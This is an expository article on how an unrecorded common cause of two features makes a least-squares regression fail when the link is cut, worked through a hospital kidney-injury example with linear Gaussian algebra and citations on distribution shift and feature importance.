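# How a hidden common cause of two features makes regression fail out of distribution

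## Features, confounders and shifts: the ideas the rest depends on

In statistics and machine learning, a regression is a formula that predicts one quantity, the outcome, from others, the features. Analysts fit it to past cases, the training data, in which they know both. The formula can do well on new cases from the same source and badly on cases from another place or year. One of many possible reasons is a hidden common cause, something nobody recorded that drives two features. The two features move together in the training data only because of this cause, and the formula gives weight to the one that has no effect on the outcome. The formula then predicts badly on later cases where the two features no longer move together.

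A hospital wants to predict how much kidney function its patients with serious infections will lose over the next week. The loss depends heavily on the severity of the infection, which the hospital doesn't record. Two recorded features increase with severity: how far the patient's blood pressure falls, and how many times staff order a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Low pressure starves the kidneys of blood, so the fall in pressure affects the outcome directly, while ordering a test has no effect on the kidneys. Suppose, as a simplification, that severity harms the kidneys only by lowering blood pressure. In the old records, patients with many lactate tests still lose more kidney function, so a formula that adds a little to the predicted loss for every test can look very good.

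Then the hospital changes its rule, and staff order lactate tests according to the laboratory's capacity that day, whatever the patient's condition. The patients are the same as before. But some people with mild infections now get ten tests, and a formula that puts weight on the count predicts heavy kidney loss for them. Some very ill people get two, and the formula underestimates their loss. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives a similar example, in which an algorithm links doctors' lactate orders with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gets worse once a new policy requires more frequent testing.

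### Equations, arrows and interventions

U is the severity (the hidden confounder), C is the fall in blood pressure (the causal feature), S is the number of tests (the non-causal feature), and Y is the loss of kidney function.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The noise (written ε) stands for everything else that affects the variable. For the hospital the equations are:

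- U = ε_U
- C = f_C(U, ε_C)
- S = f_S(U, ε_S)
- Y = f_Y(C, ε_Y)

The functions can have any shape. The next section works through a linear Gaussian model, in which the functions are weighted sums and the noise follows a bell curve.

Structural equations look like ordinary regressions, but as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference*, they also define what would happen if someone removed or replaced one of them. A causal graph shows the same structure without the functions, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are U → C, U → S and C → Y, and the arrow from U to S is the link. Leaving out an arrow from S to Y means assuming that ordering tests does not affect the kidneys.

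An intervention replaces one equation and keeps the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the old equation for the flame no longer applies. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob, because changes follow the arrows only from cause to effect.

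The hospital's new rule is an intervention on S. It replaces the equation for S with one that does not include U, so U no longer affects S. Because S does not affect U, C or Y, the intervention leaves them unchanged, and S becomes independent of all three. The number of tests then gives no information about the patient.

This relies on an assumption, which Wang and his co-authors call autonomy, that replacing one equation leaves the others valid. They warn that this assumption can fail in real systems. Giving a treatment can change how patients behave or how staff measure the outcome. In the hospital, extra lactate tests might lead doctors to treat some patients sooner and save their kidneys. S would then affect Y, and the graph would be wrong.

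Cutting a link is the extreme case, since a shift can also weaken or strengthen a link or reverse its sign. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, call this type of change an edge-strength shift and mark the links that can vary between settings as unstable. In one of their examples, the text, orientation and colouring of a chest X-ray depend on which hospital department the patient visited. If nobody records the department, a model for diagnosing pneumonia can learn an association that runs through it, and the model's diagnoses become unreliable when departments change their equipment.

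### What least squares does

For the hospital, a linear formula predicts Y as a constant plus a coefficient times C plus another coefficient times S. Each patient's error is the difference between the actual and the predicted loss, and the mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. For two patients with errors of 1 and 3, it is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, and the larger error contributes nine tenths of it. Least squares chooses the constant and the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error on the training data, without any added penalty, such as one for large coefficients.

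A predictor relies on S if its output changes when S changes. In a linear formula, that means the coefficient on S is not zero.

The calculation does not use the direction of the arrows. A nonzero coefficient on S means that S improves the prediction once the other features are in the formula, and this can happen even when S has no effect on Y. The test count by itself helps to predict kidney loss in the old records, but it may or may not still help once blood pressure is in the formula.

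### Covariate shift and concept shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, with its own distribution of data. A test is in-distribution if its data follow the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise; *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard definitions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the recorded inputs stays the same. For example, a model trained on young patients may be used on older ones, but people with the same readings face the same risks as before. Under concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the recorded inputs changes, as when a new treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with given readings. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*,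 Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use "concept shift" only when the distribution of the inputs stays the same. They use "joint shift" when several things change together, which they think is usual in healthcare. A broader definition is more useful for hidden causes, so here concept shift means any change in the distribution of the outcome given the recorded inputs, whether or not the distribution of the inputs also changes.

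Whether the hospital's new rule causes a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which variables the hospital records. Suppose it records both C and S. Among patients with the same fall in blood pressure, the test count carries no information about the kidneys, either before or after the rule. Only the distribution of the inputs changes, so this is a covariate shift. Now suppose the hospital records only S. Before the rule, a high count indicated a severe infection and heavy kidney loss, but afterwards it indicates that the laboratory was quiet that day. The distribution of the outcome given the recorded input has changed, so the same rule causes a concept shift.

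Butler and colleagues similarly object that the standard classification sorts shifts by their statistics and leaves out what caused them. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The input distribution has visibly changed, but reweighting the data, a standard correction, barely helps. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each.

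The new rule may also produce combinations of blood pressure and test count that never occurred in the training data. The training data then don't determine a distribution of Y for such patients. The usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this case, because the new distribution has nothing to be compared with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this problem with a new definition. The problem doesn't arise when the variables are Gaussian and each has some noise of its own, because every combination of values can then occur in both environments.

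### What "hidden confounding" can mean

"Hidden confounding" can mean that an unrecorded variable drives two features, as severity drives blood pressure and the test count, or that it drives a feature and the outcome. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025) use the second sense in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, where they write of "hidden confounders that influence both predictors and outcomes". Butler and colleagues also use the second sense in their "confounder shift", in which the distribution of the hidden variable changes. The distributions of the inputs, of the outcome, and of the outcome given the inputs can then all change, even if the processes that turn the hidden variable into inputs and outcomes stay constant.

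*Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of correlation. In its model, the input can be correlated with the noise in the outcome's equation, as it would be if an unrecorded variable caused both the input and the outcome. The causal feature can also be correlated with other features, as an animal's shape in a photograph is with the background.

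Treating them as the same leads to claims that are too strong. According to *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, unknown confounders make generalization out of distribution "fundamentally infeasible". This is a reasonable worry if the confounder affects the outcome by a route that no recorded feature captures, since a change in it can then alter the outcome for patients with identical records. But the claim is false in the hospital, where C is recorded. A formula that uses only blood pressure predicts exactly as well after the new rule as before, even though U is still hidden.

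The distinction does depend on C being there, though. In a causal graph, a path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a path that begins with an arrow into its starting variable is a back-door path. The only path from S to Y is of this type:

S ← U → C → Y

Wang and his co-authors explain when a path can carry an association. Holding a middle variable fixed blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path when left alone and can open it when held fixed. There are no colliders between S and Y here, so holding either U or C fixed blocks the path. U is hidden by assumption, so the path stays open unless the hospital records C, in which case S gives no further information about the kidneys.

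A cause is direct only relative to a list of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. If C is left off the list, the arrows U → C → Y shrink to a single arrow, U → Y, and the graph is S ← U → Y. The harmless-looking confounder of two features becomes a confounder of a feature and the outcome, although nothing about the patients has changed. S is now a proxy for severity, meaning a recorded variable that carries information about an unrecorded one. A rough record of C, such as "low" or "normal", blocks the path between S and Y only partly.

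An open path does not always produce a correlation, because influences along two paths can cancel exactly. Here there is only one path, so in a linear model with nonzero coefficients nothing cancels its influence.

### What "spurious correlation" can mean

In the older, statistical use, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the association comes from chance or from a third variable. The correlations between C and S and between S and Y are both spurious in this sense. A spurious correlation can still be reliable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, but it is still reasonable to use one to predict the other.

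Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious correlation" to mean a correlation between a feature and the label (the outcome a model should predict) that they would prefer the model not use. Their reasons vary. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that only 12 defined spuriousness causally. The most common objection, made in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to unseen data, while 104 papers objected that the feature is irrelevant to the task. The correlation between C and S is not spurious in this sense, because neither is the label.

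Some definitions mix the two meanings. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, starts from the statistical meaning and then formally defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. That word is awkward because the attribute does predict the label in the training data, which is what causes the problem. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an informal meaning, a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. This meaning concerns the model more than the data, so "reliance" is a clearer name for it.

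Selection can create these correlations without any common cause. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and the only horror films with that many are excellent ones, so genre is correlated with score in the training data.

### The argument in four premises

Papers that explain this failure tend to give few steps between correlation and error. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) gives the example of photographs where the country influences both the animal and the landscape, since a picture from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow in a green pasture than a camel or a desert. The paper argues that because landscape and animal are correlated, a model will probably rely on features of both, and will therefore probably do poorly in new places. Veitch and colleagues write that predictors "frequently"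 rely on a feature with no causal connection to the label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* states that the background "could easily" mislead a model.

Those adverbs cover a step that can fail. The correlation between C and S is a fact about the patients, and the coefficient on S is a fact about the formula. The patients can show a strong correlation while the formula gives S no weight at all. Written out in full, the argument that a hidden common cause of two features makes a predictor fail out of distribution needs four premises:

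1. In the training environment, C and S are correlated because U drives both.
2. The predictor that comes out of training relies on S.
3. In the test environment the link from U to S is gone, so S is independent of U, C and Y.
4. With the link gone, the predictor's reliance on S makes its mean squared error larger than it was in training.

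## A common cause in a linear Gaussian model, and what cutting the link does

With weighted sums in place of the unspecified functions, the hospital's equations become:

- U = ε_U, with variance 1
- C = aU + ε_C
- S = bU + ε_S
- Y = C + ε_Y, where ε_Y has variance 0.25

Each noise term follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of the others. All four variables are deviations from their averages, so S = 1 means one standard deviation more lactate tests than the average patient had. The coefficients a and b are both √0.8, or about 0.894.

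The variance of C is a² plus the variance of its noise. Since a² is 0.8, noise of variance 0.2 gives C a variance of 1. S has the same noise variance, so its variance is also 1. Severity then accounts for 80% of the variation in blood pressure and 80% in test counts. The variance of Y is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The covariance of two variables with mean zero is the average of their product. For the two features, the product is

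CS = (aU + ε_C)(bU + ε_S) = abU² + aUε_S + bUε_C + ε_Cε_S

The last three terms each multiply independent quantities with mean zero, so they average to zero. The average of U² is the variance of U, which is 1, so the covariance of the two features is ab = √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is also 0.8. The covariance of S and Y is 0.8 too, because Y is C plus noise that is independent of S.

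We can get the same answer from the graph, without the expansion, by using a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1921 and Pearl (2013) describes in *Linear Models*. When every variable has variance 1 and the noise terms are independent, the correlation between two variables is the sum of the path products, where each product multiplies the coefficients along one path between them that contains no collider. The only such path between C and S is C ← U → S, and its product is ab. Premise 1 therefore holds whenever a and b are both nonzero.

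### Why the usual demonstration is linear and Gaussian

Means and pairwise covariances completely determine a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which lecture slides from UC Irvine give as a reason for using linear systems. Once the covariance of S and Y is known, there is no further pattern to find, even among patients with extreme test counts. Zero covariance also implies independence, unlike in most distributions. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) notes that the average outcome given the inputs is a linear function of them. The best straight line is therefore the best predictor of any shape, so a failure in this model can't come from fitting a line to a curve.

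Pearl calls linear models a "microscope" for causal analysis because a few lines of algebra show how each assumption affects the result. They are also useful for constructing counterexamples to overly general claims. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses a linear structural model as a familiar setting for making its causal assumptions explicit.

The linear model is convenient, but it assumes that one more unit of C changes Y by the same amount for every patient. Real kidneys might tolerate a moderate fall in pressure and then fail quickly. A straight line also continues in the same direction beyond the data, so the model doesn't show the problems that more flexible predictors can have with unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

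Simulated linear data can contain clues about causal direction that real data lack. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) found that variance tends to increase along the arrows in randomly generated linear models. Sorting variables by variance put cause before effect on 97% to 100% of directed paths on average, depending on the type of graph and noise. A method for discovering causes could therefore do well on such data just by comparing variances. C and S have equal variances here, so comparing variances can't tell them apart.

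### A predictor whose only input is the test count

The failure is simplest when the hospital records S but not C, because S is then the only input and premise 2 holds as long as S predicts anything.

With one input, the least-squares coefficient is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input, which is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. The predictor is 0.8S, and its mean squared error in training is

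Var(Y) − 2 × 0.8 × Cov(S, Y) + 0.8² × Var(S) = 1.25 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.61

Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of 1.25, so the test count removes about half of it.

Now the hospital adopts its new rule, and suppose S keeps its variance of 1. The coefficient is still 0.8 because nobody has refitted the formula. The covariance of S and Y is now zero, though, so the middle term disappears:

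1.25 − 0 + 0.64 = 1.89

The error has tripled and is now about 50% higher than the error from ignoring the records and predicting the average for everyone. For patients with S = 2, the formula predicts a loss 1.6 units above average. That was correct on average under the old rule, but under the new one their average loss is the same as everyone else's.

The increase of 1.28 has two equal parts. Losing the information that S carried raises the error from 0.61 to 1.25. Still weighting S as if it carried that information adds another 0.64.

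More training data would not help, because these figures are for a predictor fitted to unlimited data from the old environment, where 0.8 is the correct coefficient.

### A training R² of r² becomes a test R² of −r²

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. A perfect predictor scores 1. Always predicting the average outcome scores 0, and a worse predictor can score below 0, according to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* in the Python library scikit-learn.

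The test-count predictor scores 1 − 0.61/1.25 = 0.512 in training and 1 − 1.89/1.25 = −0.512 after the cut. This symmetry is general. Let r be the correlation between S and Y in training, and let β be the least-squares coefficient, Cov(S, Y) / Var(S). Then

β² Var(S) = Cov(S, Y)² / Var(S) = r² Var(Y)

Since Cov(S, Y) = β Var(S), the training error is

Var(Y) − 2β² Var(S) + β² Var(S) = (1 − r²) Var(Y)

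After the cut the covariance is zero, and the test error is

Var(Y) + β² Var(S) = (1 + r²) Var(Y)

Dividing by Var(Y) and subtracting from 1 gives r² in training and −r² in the test.

The proof assumes only a least-squares line with one input and a test environment in which S and Y are uncorrelated but keep their training means and variances. It doesn't depend on S and Y being Gaussian or on why they were correlated in training. Among predictors of this kind, the ones that fit best in training therefore have the largest errors in the test environment.

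The ratio of test error to training error is (1 + r²) / (1 − r²). This is about 3.1 in the hospital example but would be 19 if r² were 0.9, so a large ratio may reflect little more than how predictable the outcome was before the link was cut. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that error rises about 18 times in its linear Gaussian demonstration, regardless of sample size. That demonstration changes more than cutting the link would, because the hidden cause of the non-causal feature also affects the outcome directly, and the test environment reverses the feature's correlation with the outcome. The figure of 18 is therefore specific to that design and doesn't show how much error rises in general when a link is cut.

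### What replaces the missing influence

"Cutting the link" leaves open what S depends on afterwards. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, compare an arrow to a wire. Someone who cuts the wire still has to feed the open end with something, and they propose an independent copy of the original source. For the hospital this means

S = bU′ + ε_S

where U′ has the same distribution as U but no connection with the patient. S keeps its variance of 1, which is the case worked out above.

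They illustrate the idea with a vaccine that older people request more often and that also fails more often in older people. Cutting the arrow from wanting the vaccine to getting it corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be to randomly assign last year's test counts to patients.

Another way to cut the link is to delete the term bU and leave S = ε_S. As Janzing and colleagues note, holding a cause fixed in a linear model removes the variance it contributed, here 0.8, which leaves S with a variance of only 0.2. The coefficient is still 0.8, and the error is

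1.25 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 1.378

The predictor's weight on S is just as wrong, but S now varies so little that the predictions stay close to the average. Whenever S is independent of Y, the error is 1.25 plus 0.64 times the average of S².

| Environment | Average of S² | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.61 | 0.512 |
| Cut: old test counts dealt out at random | 1 | 1.89 | −0.512 |
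| Cut: no severity term in the equation for S | 0.2 | 1.378 | −0.102 |
| Cut: everyone gets the old average count | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Changing the average number of tests also affects the error. Suppose the new rule is to order tests as if every patient's severity were one standard deviation above average. S is then 0.894 plus noise of variance 0.2, so the average of S² is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and the error is 1.89, the same as when the counts are assigned at random. Reports of the effect of a cut should therefore give the mean and variance of S after the cut.

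### Shuffling the column

An analyst can imitate a cut without waiting for a new rule by randomly shuffling the values in the S column of a patient table and leaving the other columns alone. This reassigns the test counts among the patients. The S column keeps its mean and variance but no longer has any systematic relation to the rest of the table.

Janzing and colleagues also suggest a random permutation as a simple way to simulate the independent copy. Their procedure would permute the source, U, which the hospital hasn't recorded. Permuting S instead works here because S affects nothing else in the model. Under both procedures, S keeps its old distribution but is independent of U, C and Y.

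Leo Breiman introduced the same operation in 2001 to measure how important a feature is to a predictor. Gregorutti and colleagues proved that for Gaussian variables and the best predictor, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by twice its squared coefficient times its variance. For the test count this is 2 × 0.64 × 1 = 1.28, the gap between 0.61 and 1.89. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give a version that assumes nothing about the distribution and holds for any least-squares fit on its own training data, averaged over all possible shuffles. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the same doubled figure for shuffling and proposes a measure that equals the squared coefficient when the feature has variance 1. In the hospital this would be 0.64, the part of the increase that comes from acting on a meaningless count.

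Hooker and Mentch oppose measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values. If the feature is correlated with others, shuffling creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men, and the score depends on how the predictor extrapolates to them. They simulated an outcome that was a linear function of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks made those two look more important than three other features with the same true coefficient. Linear regression ranked the features correctly.

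The objection mostly doesn't apply when the shuffle is meant to imitate a cut. Under the new rule, some patients with a large fall in pressure will have very few tests, and a predictor that handles them badly in the shuffled data will make the same errors in the hospital. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles, designed so that the new data points follow the original distribution. These may well be better for measuring importance, but they would preserve the correlation between C and S, so they would not imitate the hospital's new rule.

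### The excess error of any linear predictor

The arithmetic for the test count is a special case of a formula for any number of inputs. Let x be the list of inputs and w the list of weights, so that the prediction is wᵀx, the sum of each input times its weight. Let w* be the weights with the lowest mean squared error in the test environment. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs there, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. If all variables have mean zero in the test environment, the amount by which the error of w exceeds that of w* is

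(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*)

To see why, let e = Y − w*ᵀx be the error of the best weights. This error is uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise a small change to some weight would reduce the average squared error. The error of w is e − (w − w*)ᵀx. Squaring and averaging gives the average of e², plus the expression above, plus a cross term that is zero because e is uncorrelated with the inputs.

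Take both C and S as possible inputs. The best weights are (1, 0), with an error of 0.25 from the noise in Y. The test-count predictor has weights (0, 0.8), so the difference is (−1, 0.8), and the excess is

Var(C) + 0.64 Var(S) − 1.6 Cov(C, S)

In training this is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, and adding 0.25 gives 0.61. After the cut it is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, and adding 0.25 gives 1.89. The weights are equally far from the best ones in both environments, but in training the errors from leaving out C and putting weight on S largely cancelled because C and S rose and fell together. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) uses the same quadratic formula and notes that it reduces to the squared distance between the two lists of weights when the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Randomly redistributing the test counts meets both conditions.

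It is easy to use the wrong w* when calculating excess error. With S as the only recorded input, the best weight is 0.8 in training and 0 after the cut. Measuring against the test value correctly gives the trained predictor an excess of 0.64 over the unavoidable 1.25. Measuring against the training value would give it an excess of zero, even though its error has tripled. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) avoids this by defining the optimal weights as those that minimize the error in the target environment.

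*Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) instead assumes that the same weights are best in both environments. This holds, for example, when the average outcome given the inputs is linear and doesn't change between environments. A hospital that records both features meets that condition, and the weights (1, 0) are best both before and after the new rule. For a hospital that records only S, the new rule is a concept shift and the assumption fails.

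### The excess error of a predictor of any shape

Many predictors aren't linear, and a second formula covers those. Let h(C, S) be any predictor, and let h̄(C) be its output averaged over S for a given value of C. If S is independent of C and Y in the test environment, then

average of (h − Y)² = average of (h̄ − Y)² + average of (h − h̄)²

To prove this, we write h − Y as (h − h̄) + (h̄ − Y) and consider patients who share a value of C. Among them, h − h̄ varies only with S and averages to zero, while h̄ − Y varies only with Y. Since S and Y are independent, the average of the product of these two terms is the product of their averages, which is zero. All the variation in the output that comes from S therefore adds to the error.

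For the predictor 0.8S, h̄ is zero for everyone, and the formula gives 1.25 + 0.64 = 1.89. The formula also applies to a cruder rule that only checks whether a patient had more tests than average and predicts that group's average loss before the cut, which is 0.64 above or below the overall mean. The rule's output has a variance of about 0.41, so its error is 0.84 in training and 1.66 after the cut.

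*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) proves the same equation in an appendix under a weaker condition. S may still be correlated with C in the test environment, as long as S gives no information about Y beyond what C gives. Complete independence is a special case of this condition.

The equation compares h with its own averaged version on the same test data, while premise 4 compares the test error with the training error. A predictor with hand-set weights, C + 0.3S, relies on S and would do better without it, but its error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 both before and after the cut.

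### The same failure in algorithm selection

Tanaka and colleagues also looked for this kind of reliance in a practical prediction task, algorithm selection. An optimization algorithm searches for the input that gives a function its lowest value, and different algorithms suit different functions. Algorithm selection means predicting which algorithm will do best on a function, using features computed from a sample of the function's values.

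Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find. Stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how such an algorithm searches, but it does change many of the features. In their Rubber Ruler Test, Tanaka and colleagues train a predictor on ordinary problems, apply random stretches to the test problems, run the algorithms again and measure the predictor's R².

The main experiment used two algorithms of this type, BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead. A neural network predicted the probability that BIPOP CMA-ES would win, using 59 features computed from values already rescaled to a standard range. The network was trained on 2,400 variants of 24 standard functions and tested on 240 other variants of the same functions. Stretching changed 23 of the features but none of the 14,880 algorithm runs on each stretched test set, so the correct answers stayed the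 same.

The network's R² fell from 0.85 on the ordinary problems to 0.23 on the stretched ones, and its mean squared error rose from 0.023 to 0.118. A network trained on only the 36 unchanging features had an R² of 0.45 on both test sets, much worse than the full network on the ordinary problems but better on the stretched ones. With four more sets of random stretches, the full network's R² was even lower, between −0.04 and 0.13. The R² of random forests and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

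The hospital's model helps explain these results, though the match is loose. A plausible common cause is the function that a problem comes from, since it influences both the scale of the values and their order, and the order determines which algorithm performs best. But the stretching only partly cuts the link. As Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge, the 23 features still carry some valid information afterwards, so the condition for their equation holds only for part of what those features measure. The network could also use the 36 unchanging features. This would explain why its R² fell to 0.23 rather than to the −0.85 that the reversal rule would predict for a single input after a complete cut.

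The evidence that the full network's R² fell is stronger than the evidence that the smaller set of features is better. When Tanaka and colleagues resampled the test problems but kept the same 24 functions, the 95% interval for the smaller set's advantage after stretching was 0.07 to 0.34. When they also resampled the functions, that interval widened to −0.10 to 0.62, so it is unclear whether the smaller set would be better on other functions. The fall in the full network's R² was still clear, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.09.

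They also tried two remedies. The first, computing all features from the ranks of the values, gave an R² of 0.66 with or without stretching. The second, adding a stretched copy of every training problem, raised the original network's R² from about 0.25 to 0.58 on new kinds of stretch, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.75 on ordinary problems. Adding 2,400 ordinary problems instead left R² on stretched problems at 0.23.

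## When the cause is measured exactly: why least squares gives the other feature no weight

The test-count predictor failed in a hospital that had no record of blood pressure. Suppose instead that the hospital records both features and fits Y on C and S together. The two features are still correlated at 0.8, the count still goes up with kidney loss in the old records, and the new rule still removes the link. But with enough data, least squares puts no weight on the count, and the formula predicts as well after the new rule as before. Premises 1 and 3 hold but premise 2 is false, so correlation between features isn't enough to make a regression fail out of distribution.

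At the minimum of the mean squared error, the formula's errors are uncorrelated with each input. This gives one equation per weight:

- For C: w_C Var(C) + w_S Cov(C, S) = Cov(C, Y), which is w_C + 0.8w_S = 1
- For S: w_C Cov(C, S) + w_S Var(S) = Cov(S, Y), which is 0.8w_C + w_S = 0.8

Multiplying the equation for C by 0.8 and subtracting it from the equation for S leaves 0.36w_S = 0, so w_S is 0 and w_C is 1. The prediction is C, so the error is ε_Y, which has a mean square of 0.25. The new rule changes neither C nor Y, so the mean squared error is still 0.25 after the cut.

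The same thing happens at any correlation ρ short of 1. The two equations then give

(1 − ρ²) w_S = Cov(S, Y) − ρ Cov(C, Y)

Both terms on the right equal ρ, because Y is C plus independent noise. Even when the correlation is 0.99, the weight on the test count is zero.

### What the test count adds to blood pressure

In a regression with several inputs, the coefficient on a feature depends only on the part of it that the other inputs can't linearly predict. The best linear prediction of S from C is 0.8C. The remainder, S − 0.8C, has a variance of 0.36, and its covariance with Y is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the coefficient on S is 0.

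The remainder is still correlated with severity. Their covariance is b − 0.8a, or about 0.18, so a patient who had more tests than their blood pressure would suggest is probably also more ill than it would suggest. This doesn't change the patient's expected loss of kidney function, because in this model severity harms the kidneys only by lowering blood pressure, and the hospital already knows how far the pressure fell. Two patients with C = 1 have the same expected loss even if one had an average number of tests and the other had two standard deviations more.

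### The assumptions behind the zero

A shorter proof shows more clearly what the result needs. With weights (1, 0), the error is ε_Y, which is independent of both inputs. No small change to either weight can then reduce the mean squared error, and since that error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, (1, 0) is its minimum. The proof relies on five assumptions:

1. The hospital records C without error.
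2. U affects Y only through C.
3. The formula has the right form. Here, the average of Y is a linear function of C.
4. Least squares has no penalty on the size of the coefficients.
5. C and S are not perfectly correlated.

If assumption 1 or 2 fails, the error left after fitting C alone is generally correlated with S, so least squares gives S some weight. Using the wrong functional form can have the same effect, and a penalty on the weights can favour spreading weight over both features. If assumption 5 fails, other weights fit the training data equally well.

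The proof doesn't use the equations for C and S. Severity could affect blood pressure and test counts through any function, with noise from any distribution, and the weight on S would still be zero. For the error to stay at 0.25 after the cut, we also need autonomy, which means that the new rule leaves the equation for Y unchanged.

### How to tell whether a cut is a covariate shift

The cut is a covariate shift if the other recorded inputs block every back-door path from S to Y, meaning every path that starts with an arrow into S. Among patients who share those inputs, S can then be associated with Y only through its own effects, which the cut doesn't change. If a back-door path stays open, the cut is a concept shift, because S loses information about Y that it carried in training.

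In the hospital, recording either U or C is enough to block the only such path.

| Recorded inputs | Type of shift | Weights from training | Error before the cut | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Concept | 0.8 on S | 0.61 | 1.89 |
| C and S | Covariate | 1 on C, 0 on S | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| U and S | Covariate | 0.894 on U, 0 on S | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last row describes a hospital that scores severity exactly but doesn't record blood pressure. Its predictions are worse than those from C because they miss the variation in blood pressure that severity doesn't explain. But the cut doesn't make them any worse, so an input can protect the formula from the cut without being a direct cause of Y.

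A covariate shift leaves the best weights unchanged when the formula has the right form, but it doesn't guarantee a zero weight on S. If extra tests led to earlier treatment, for example, S would affect Y and get a nonzero weight. Cutting the link from U would still be a covariate shift, and the weight would still be correct.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction between covariate shift and confounding. It compares ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the data, with invariant risk minimization, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in each of several training environments. Under covariate shift, both methods converge on the average outcome given the inputs and need similar amounts of data. If a confounder affects both the label and a non-causal feature, ordinary training keeps using that feature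 even with infinite data.

They also compared invariant risk minimization with ordinary training on four versions of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. In one version, the examples were selected in a way that correlated colour with label and made the change in distribution a covariate shift. Neither method was clearly better on that version. The other three involved confounders, labels that influenced the colour, or both. On these, invariant risk minimization did much better out of distribution, and ordinary training did poorly however much data it had.

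### The same result with many features

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a version of the zero-weight result for d causal features and d non-causal ones, when the outcome is a linear function of the causal features plus independent noise.

To measure how much a predictor has learned from the non-causal features, they combine one case's non-causal features with an unrelated case's causal features, then take the covariance between the resulting prediction and the first case's outcome. In the hospital example, the prediction uses one patient's test count and another patient's blood pressure. For a linear formula, the covariance is 0.8w_S, which is 0.64 for the test-count predictor and zero for the weights (1, 0).

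Their Proposition 4.1 has two parts. The first applies when there is no penalty and no input column in the training data is an exact linear combination of the others. The covariance is then exactly zero when averaged over the noise in the training outcomes.

The second part is about a single fitted formula, and it also requires that the features are Gaussian, that the number of cases n grows faster than d, and that the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix stay bounded and away from zero. The last condition excludes features that are nearly copies of each other. With high probability, the covariance is then at most of order log d / √d, which shrinks as d grows.

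The first part follows from writing out the least-squares weights. Let Z be the table of training inputs, e the list of noise terms in the training outcomes, and w* the true weights. Then

ŵ = w* + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀe

The true weights on the non-causal features are zero. The other term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the inputs.

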